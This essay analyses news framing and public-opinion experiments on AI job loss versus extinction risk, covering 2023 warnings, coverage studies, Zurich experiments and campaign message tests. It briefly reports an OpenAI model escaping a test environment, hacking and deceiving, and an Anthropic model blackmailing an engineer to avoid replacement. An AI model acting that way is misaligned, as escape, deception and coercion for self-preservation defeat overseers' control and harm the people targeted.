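The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March but came out on 28 March, according to a critical reply from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

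The letter belongs mainly to the catastrophic-risk frame, but it also raises job loss. The second of the four questions in its best-known passage is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The others are about propaganda, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and losing control of civilisation. The signatories also ask for well-funded institutions to deal with the economic disruption they expect from AI, a demand that Fortune (2023) included in its story the next day. The letter's notes cite both an early study of how language models could affect the labour market and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about losing control of AI. The drafters evidently saw unemployment and loss of control as results of the same progress, which is the premise of the audience hypothesis.

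### What the 300 million counted

The Goldman Sachs figure measures work, and most of the headlines turned it into a number of people. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, reached it in four steps:

1. They took a US database that describes the tasks of more than 900 occupations, and judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity.
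2. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point scale of difficulty.
3. For each occupation, they estimated how much of the workload AI could take over, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They ruled out automation in jobs with a lot of physical or outdoor work.
4. They averaged the results across the workforce, which gave about a quarter of all work in the United States and Europe. Extending the estimate to the rest of the world brought it down to 18 percent, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

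If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four bookkeepers, that would add up to one full-time job, but all four could keep their jobs and spend the freed time on something else. Hatzius and colleagues expected this to be the usual outcome. For illustration, they assumed that AI would replace a worker only where it could do at least half of the job. On that assumption, it would replace 7 percent of US employment, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. When they assumed weaker or stronger AI, the share of US work exposed to automation ranged from about 15 to 35 percent.

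Some outlets kept closer than others to what the Goldman Sachs economists had written. Toh wrote for CNN, in *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI*, that the jobs could be "automated in some way" and quoted the economists' view that AI would assist most workers. The Independent used "hit" in its headline, *Generative AI could hit 300 million jobs, Goldman Sachs says*. The trade press went further. Silicon Republic published *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023), and SHRM, an association of personnel managers, published *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), which opened by saying that the jobs "could be eliminated". The economists had themselves written that AI could "substitute" up to a quarter of current work, so "replace" had some basis, but it was a mistake to apply the word to whole jobs.

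Most of these stories also mentioned that new occupations have historically made up for lost ones. But within three days, their headlines had turned a report on productivity into a story about job displacement. The report's title refers to economic growth, and Goldman Sachs led its own public summary with a 7 percent rise in world output. Toh also misreported the growth figure as a boost of 7 percent annually for ten years, which would nearly double the world economy. The economists meant that annual output would eventually be 7 percent higher than without AI.

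At least one news story about the job forecast also referred to the pause letter. The second paragraph of SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) mentions in passing that some leaders and thinkers wanted to pause the AI boom, but doesn't indicate that the letter's signatories feared anything worse than unemployment.

The 300 million figure was still appearing years later, now over a ten-year period, in The News International's *AI to disrupt 300m jobs over next decade, Goldman Sachs predicts*. By January 2026, some of the vocabulary of extinction had also appeared in job forecasts, as in Fortune's headline about newer Goldman calculations, *Humans could go the way of horses* (2026).

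### An extinction statement that left jobs out

The statement of 30 May was much narrower than the March pause letter. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that none of these three executives had signed the March letter.

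The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned the immediate dangers of malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, but not unemployment. The statement, by then the most prominent warning about AI, also left out jobs, which the most prominent warning two months earlier had included.

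The company heads among the signatories made the statement bigger news and also easier to distrust. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that its columnist Brian Merchant had called apocalyptic talk good marketing for someone in Altman's position. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation.

### What changed in the coverage

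The best measurement of this period is in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

They then ran software that labels each sentence with semantic frames. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word calls up, such as someone warning somebody about something for the word "warn", so it is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. The researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger. The share of articles containing at least one of them rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent afterwards. Warnings grew most, from 37 occurrences to 845.

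The danger frames also cover theft, arrests, weapons and even the word "problem", so their increase does not necessarily mean a surge of extinction stories. Two of the researchers read 400 of the sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, while vague references to the risks of AI roughly doubled. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, made up about 1.9 percent of the total in both periods.

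The data also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so they include the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement. The researchers excluded paywalled sites and found articles through Google, which may favour recent articles and exaggerate the growth.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a much smaller Swedish study, covers a longer period. The researchers searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics divided these up and labelled each by topic. Sixteen were about ethics, ten about regulation, nine about risk, six about the economy and five about the labour market. The coders also noted whether risk was central to the argument. Short-term risks were stressed in 31 pieces and long-term or existential risks in 11, while risk was not a main theme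 in the other 32.

By these labels, there were as many economic and labour-market pieces together (11) as pieces about long-term risk (11), whereas Allaham and colleagues found a ratio of 3.5 to 1 in news from 27 countries. But with numbers this small, a few articles make a large difference. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and without them the ratio would have been 11 to 7. Even if the 74 pieces were a random sample of a larger debate, nine articles about risk would be compatible with a true share of about 6 to 22 percent. These are also opinion pieces, which depend on who chooses to write and whom editors accept. Eight of the 11 long-term pieces had only academic authors, three came from industry or mixed teams, and none came from politicians or campaign groups.

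The Swedish material can show who argued and roughly when. Pieces about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, and pieces about long-term risks increased more modestly. Writers were therefore paying more attention to present harms in the same months that extinction became a respectable subject for an opinion page.

### The complaint that extinction is a distraction

An early version of the argument that followed appeared in two of the Swedish pieces. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran a piece whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The computer scientist Moa Johansson, who co-wrote that piece, later worked on the Swedish study, where a colleague coded her article.

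After the pause letter, critics around the world made the same complaint. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made the most careful case for it in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on workers and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case the letter's signatories had chosen a speculative version and passed over one that was already hurting people. They said fears about existential risk had "sucked up the oxygen" and drawn resources away from urgent problems. Their strongest point was that a pause does nothing for artists whose work AI companies have used without payment, and that debating it takes time from discussing a tax on those companies that could fund the arts.

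Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a similar argument in the DAIR Institute's reply. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power as harms. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, calling ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

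The extinction statement drew a second round of criticism. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan asked why the company heads who signed it did not shut down their data centres if they thought the threat as pressing as a pandemic or a war. In June the editors of Nature argued that doomsday talk encourages an international race that suits technology firms and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* and a paper by academic ethicists made similar arguments. The ethicists also blamed the reporters who invite such predictions, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

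Few of the critics explained how the distraction would work. Blake Richards and three co-authors came closest in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They wrote that attention is finite and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so one alarming subject can take up a whole society's attention. This is close to Zhu's theory of competing issues, although Richards and his co-authors were mainly worried that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war would lose attention.

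Job loss falls on both sides of this dispute. Bruinsma and colleagues count it among the short-term risks that critics wanted to discuss. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, class the end of all jobs as speculative, along with extinction. The labour problems they called real were low pay and lost bargaining power. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT, for example, earned less than two dollars an hour. Someone could therefore agree with the critics and still want fewer stories about 300 million jobs.

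Price and Connelly (2023) defended the warnings in *Nature and the Machines*, objecting that *Nature*'s editors had ignored how much worse it would be to dismiss a real risk of extinction than to take a false one seriously. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people did not have to choose between addressing AI's present problems and preventing a catastrophe, since work on the first could also help with the second. Researchers in Zurich later tested the complaint about the warnings on readers, and critics revived it in September 2026.

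### Looking for the missing attention

Whether attention really moved is a question of fact, and events in the rest of 2023 allow a rough check.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of extinction diverts money and lawmakers' time, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. But at the two-day AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November, catastrophic risk did displace job loss from the agenda. Three of the four roundtables on risk were related to existential danger, and the organisers had said beforehand that national governments and other international processes were better suited to deal with misinformation, bias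 and mass automation.

People searched Google for critics such as Bender and Gebru, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute, about as often during and after the spring as before, or more often. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards, adjusted for the general growth of interest in AI, searches for existential risk had little effect on searches for most of these topics. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Several critics, including Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. The warnings had probably given reporters a reason to call them.

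In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. On 1 November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI.

All of this evidence counts against a large diversion, but none of it is strong. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may reflect choices they made before the warnings. The model of Google searches is only right if no hidden cause affected interest in both subjects, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news. Interest in present harms could also have grown, but by less than it would have without the extinction statement. The search terms covered bias, ethics, copyright and autonomous weapons, but not unemployment, so the evidence is relevant to the critics' general complaint but hardly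 at all to whether extinction stories drew readers away from job stories.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Ryazanov and colleagues' counts provide a real example of the problem with comparing shares. The software attached about 7.6 times as many labels to sentences about AI after ChatGPT's launch as before, so any theme that grew by less than that lost ground as a share:

| Semantic frame | Occurrences before | Occurrences after | Share of all labels |
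|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | rose from 0.08% to 0.23% |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | fell from 0.13% to 0.12% |
| Businesses | 895 | 5,901 | fell from 1.83% to 1.59% |

The Catastrophe and Businesses frames are rough measures of catastrophic and economic coverage because they detect single words. The counts for both grew more than sixfold while their shares fell, though the fall in the catastrophe share is small enough to be due to chance.

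An invented example makes the arithmetic plainer. Imagine a newspaper that prints 2,000 stories a month on all subjects, before and after a boom in AI news:

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All AI stories | 50 | 300 |
| Economic stories | 15 | 120 |
| Catastrophic-risk stories | 5 | 15 |
| Catastrophic risk as a share of AI stories | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophic risk as a share of the whole paper | 0.25% | 0.75% |

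Economic stories outnumbered stories about catastrophe by three to one before the boom and by eight to one after it. Ryazanov and colleagues contrast two kinds of reader, those who read only the AI stories and general readers, who pick up whatever is in the news. In this example, catastrophe has become half as common for people who read only the AI stories, but general readers are three times as likely as before to come across a story about it.

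Job stories could still have limited coverage of catastrophic risk. Without them, the newspaper might have printed 30 stories about it instead of 15, and neither the shares nor the counts show whether it would have. Subjects other than AI certainly lost space, since the newspaper had to fit in 250 more stories about AI.

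## Experiments on what readers take from each kind of story

Unlike counts of articles, experiments can show what people would have thought after reading a different article, because researchers assign the articles at random. If one group reads about extinction and a similar group doesn't, any later difference in their answers comes from the reading or from chance.

In 2023, critics claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Political scientists in Zurich have since tested this claim in experiments on thousands of people. There is much less evidence on whether job stories distract people from the risk of extinction, and a good part of it comes from campaigners and political consultants who mainly wanted to know which message works best.

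### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in all:

- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

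Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one about existential threats, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

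Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a given outcome or be capable of causing it, which the paper calls "capability". Hoes and Gilardi later realised that answers to this question could mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

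The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
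| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted values in the last column correct for this.

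The extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing existential harm. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's length. On the ten-point version in Study 3, they rose by about 3 percent of the scale's length, and the rise was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

Six of the other seven changes are positive, but all seven should be negative if extinction stories distracted people from present harms. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating for present harms about two thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential harm.

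The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. Perhaps biased software seemed less serious to people who had just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 had a larger sample and did not find the same drop, but all its participants were American, so it can't rule out a drop among British readers.

A non-significant result can hide a real effect if the study is too small, but that is less of a problem for Study 3. Its unadjusted p-values imply that, on each of the three ten-point ratings of present harms, five extinction headlines are unlikely to have lowered American readers' scores by more than about a fifth of a point.

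All four groups in Study 3 thought existential harm less likely than present harms and AI less capable of causing it, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably did not use the ten-point scale to compare numbers of victims, since it is hard to believe that people think human extinction would be no worse than biased software. Still, the ratings suggest that the main obstacle to warning people about extinction is that they find it implausible.

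### The direction that matters for job stories

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms. The reverse question is whether job-loss stories reduce concern about extinction. Their experiments collected data that could answer part of this question, since one group read only about present harms and participants also rated existential risks. But the article reports no estimate of how the present-harm headlines affected concern about extinction. A chart shows each group's average ratings, but the article doesn't test that difference. The data are public, so another researcher could estimate the effect without running a new experiment.

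Even that calculation would not isolate job loss. Hoes and Gilardi name it as one of the harms that worried people most, along with ethical problems, bias and misinformation, but their paper gives no separate effect for it. A picture caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that, according to the study, we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. The paper's main results combine job loss with other present harms, so they don't support a claim about jobs alone. The paper also doesn't report whether the headlines about AI's benefits, the nearest thing in the study to a productivity frame, made people more or less worried about extinction.

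We also can't infer how stories about job loss and misinformation affect fear of extinction from how extinction stories affect worry about those harms. Many people have come across misinformation or know someone who has lost a job, so a few headlines about extinction are unlikely to reduce those worries. Fear of extinction depends much more on what people read, and could be easier to weaken as well as to strengthen.

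A story about job loss may not make people worry more about jobs. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and a colleague gave people a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. Some read that this would happen in 2026, others in 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, telling people that the change was close did not significantly increase their worry. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". These beliefs may have weakened since 2024, now that people have seen more of what AI can do, but both hypotheses depend on job stories having some effect on readers.

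### Why readers can't settle what editors do

The Zurich participants saw their headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted a week or what would happen after months of similar stories. They read only headlines and opening lines, and could not choose which ones. At home, someone who clicks on an article about extinction may have no time left for one about layoffs.

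The ratings also let participants report high concern about every risk, for example by giving both bias and extinction a nine out of ten. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants for rankings, which require putting one item ahead of another, and invited them to sign a petition, but the article's test of distraction relies on the ratings.

Even if every reader were equally worried about jobs and extinction, and no article ever changed this, an editor with one free slot on the front page would still have to choose between them. So would a committee chair with one hearing left before the summer. Zhu's theory of competing issues depends on this kind of limit, which the Zurich experiments removed by giving every group its own five headlines.

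*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make harms that researchers have already documented less visible.

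It takes several steps to show that talk of one AI risk distracts institutions from another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of this claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and people then became more worried about extinction because AI was advancing faster. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms. Likewise, blaming job stories for a lack of action on extinction requires showing that the stories changed what an institution did and that it would otherwise have dealt with extinction.

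In 2023, Arvind Narayanan argued that fears about existential risk were drawing attention away from urgent problems. Responding to the Zurich paper, he said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished distraction in individuals, which the paper tested, from distraction among the coalitions that try to influence policy, and thought that neither had happened. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, AI safety groups and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His view is worth taking seriously because he is a leading critic, but it is his interpretation of events and not a measurement.

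### Longer articles, larger effects

Other experiments suggest that the amount people read matters. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave Americans a single sentence about AI, sometimes with pictures of real digital assistants or frightening film robots. The negative sentence included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such sentence and 59 percent of those who read a positive one.

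A survey experiment in May 2024 used whole articles and found larger effects. Its 3,165 American participants were matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve work, health care, public safety and education. Another read a gloomy 405-word article on the same subjects, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

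The positive article raised the average score by 0.40 points on an index of AI's expected effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, and the negative article lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one did not reduce it. Because the index combines all five subjects, this result does not isolate the effect on expectations about jobs either.

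These effects may be larger than they would be among ordinary readers. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so only fairly patient people remained in the two reading groups. The control group had no such filter, which may be one reason it ended with 1,330 people while the reading groups ended with 829 and 877.

The negative article was about everyday dangers, such as errors, surveillance and children who no longer learn to write. Yet people who had read it agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. They also had less trust in science to solve problems. So reading about ordinary harms can make people more cautious about AI in general, which is one condition for the audience hypothesis to hold. The experiment did not measure views on extinction, and someone can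 want careful testing without thinking AI could kill everyone.

### Campaigners compare their messages

Campaigners have reason to compare job loss with extinction directly, since they have to choose which message to use. Their tests are closer to the subject than the academic ones, but most measure which message performs best, not how one message changes the effect of another.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an experiment in which 1,063 American adults compared 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

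Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Warnings about attacks with weapons of mass destruction had modest success, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such an attack would be a catastrophe by most definitions, so the test doesn't show that people reject every warning of mass death. They may find it easier to imagine terrorists with a weapon than an AI system that escapes control.

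Three messages per theme are also very few. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, people chose the theme as best and as worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might have changed that theme's average too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

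Respondents must pick the most persuasive of four messages, so someone who picks one about jobs can't also pick the one about extinction, even if both made her want to sign a petition. The scores therefore show that job messages are stronger than extinction messages, but extinction messages may still have an effect. The test had no comparison group that read no message, so it can't measure how much any message increased willingness to act.

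Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors come from Seismic, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want public pressure for rules that would reduce all AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. They acknowledge that their psychological explanations for the failure of extinction messages, such as people's wish to avoid thinking about death, come from research on other subjects. They also acknowledge that their hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules against catastrophe is untested, and warn that this anger could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

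According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a group that researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The group's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed spending $52,750 on message experiments in Britain and the United States and on sharing the results.

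The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably measures each harm against the most effective one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that overall figure doesn't show which texts persuaded them.

Extinction was a weak call to action in both tests. The results for job loss differed, partly because the tests compared it with different themes. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British one did not test harm to children. Something about job loss may also discourage people from acting. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people who blame themselves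 for not retraining may not be angry with anyone.

The essay that reports the British trial also compares turnout. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a small-town petition in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes a minute and a march can take a whole day, so the difference may be due as much to the effort as to the message.

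### Political tests without an extinction message

Two other American studies tested economic messages about AI without comparing them with a warning of extinction. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments with more than 1,000 campaign and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026. The experiments measured how much each video increased support for the Democratic Party, and populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. The sample script includes the claim that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and an accusation that big companies plan to fire everyone and keep the profits.

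*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the report a Democratic Party messaging document and objected to the design of its questions. The first criticism is fair, since the report scores its videos by the votes they might win. Even with perfect questions, that score couldn't measure whether viewers became more afraid of losing control of AI.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Among voters, 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. Their agreement may just reflect what they already believed. The survey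 came from the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI.

Another part of the same survey suggests that people do care about AI getting out of control, even though extinction scored low as a message. Asked when AI companies should face major fines, 69 percent chose a case in which an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, and 70 percent chose one in which a chatbot persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. A power cut is far less serious than extinction, but the failure of control is similar. People may find such a case easier to accept because the damage is specific and they can say who should pay for it.

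In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he disagrees with them. Ng has his own policy position to defend, since he supports a White House plan to override some state AI laws. Still, his complaint points to a risk for campaigners who lead with jobs when their real concern is extinction. If their audience finds out, it may trust them less on both issues.

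### Jobs first, then catastrophe

Only one of these tests tried to lead people from present worries to catastrophic ones. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message with four parts:

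1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself.
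4. Government action: safety tests, compulsory reports of incidents, an emergency off switch, and limits on chip exports, among other measures.

The firm had expected that starting with current worries would make the message credible enough to introduce catastrophic risks. In the July round, this was not enough. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

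For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. People who might have dismissed the future problems as scaremongering now took them seriously, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says it had not expected to need a real example. This fits the Zurich ratings, in which people doubted the likelihood of existential harm more than its importance.

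The result gives the audience hypothesis some support, but less than it seems to. Both rounds began with current problems, so nobody can tell whether that opening helped or whether the incident would have been just as persuasive on its own. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The published findings omit the number of participants and the source of funding. The research was meant to find a case for regulation that works with both parties.

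Participants in the first round also supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners who want safety tests and incident reports may not need to persuade people that extinction is possible. Persuading people of this would matter more for campaigners who want to halt AI development, which is hard to justify by concerns about privacy or electricity bills alone.

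A simple experiment could properly test the audience hypothesis. Researchers could give half the participants an article about AI and job loss, and the other half an article of the same length on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then read the same article about extinction and rate how likely and how serious the danger is. The job-loss group should give higher ratings than the other group if job stories make people more receptive to warnings about catastrophic risk, and lower ratings if they reduce concern about it. A third group could first read about an AI bubble, since economic stories rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

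### Whether worries about AI add up

Many people in AI safety think that fear of job loss and fear of catastrophe reinforce each other rather than compete. They argue that a new reason to fear a technology rarely makes the old reasons look weaker. A driver who learns that her car has faulty brakes doesn't become less worried about the airbags, and may well wonder what else the manufacturer got wrong.

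The rise in concern about present harms in Study 1 fits this argument, though the evidence was weaker in Study 3. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also argues that concerns about AI "stack". Its example is a parent who first worries about AI companions for children, learns why companies can't make them reliably safe, and then sees what the same weakness would mean in other systems. No experiment has followed people through such a change.

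The argument is weaker for people who have already taken sides. Someone who has campaigned for years about bias or extinction may see the other subject as competition for money and staff, even if a casual reader worries about both. Readers may also miss the difference between the two subjects. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, considers whether comparing AI to other major threats puts people off, but also notes that such comparisons might stop people from thinking the warning is only about lesser problems such as job loss. A message that starts with jobs could encourage that misunderstanding.

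A person can also fear both job loss and extinction, but a remedy for one may not address the other. A halt to AI development would protect many jobs and reduce the risk of extinction, so someone who fears extinction can easily support it for both reasons. Someone who fears only for their job could instead support measures that don't limit what AI companies build. The Blue Rose script, for instance, promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing. Companies and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for these measures.

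## May 2025: Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs

Heads of AI companies, like campaigners, choose which danger to talk about. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Two years later he made headlines by warning about white-collar jobs.

In an interview published on 28 May in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. He also proposed a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue companies made each time someone used their models, to be redistributed.

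The article touches on loss of control twice, though it doesn't mention extinction. It reported that Anthropic's newest model had resorted to blackmail in a test, threatening to reveal an engineer's affair after reading that he planned to replace it. Amodei also said that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create, and that without that leverage "things become kind of scary".

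### How other outlets took up the forecast

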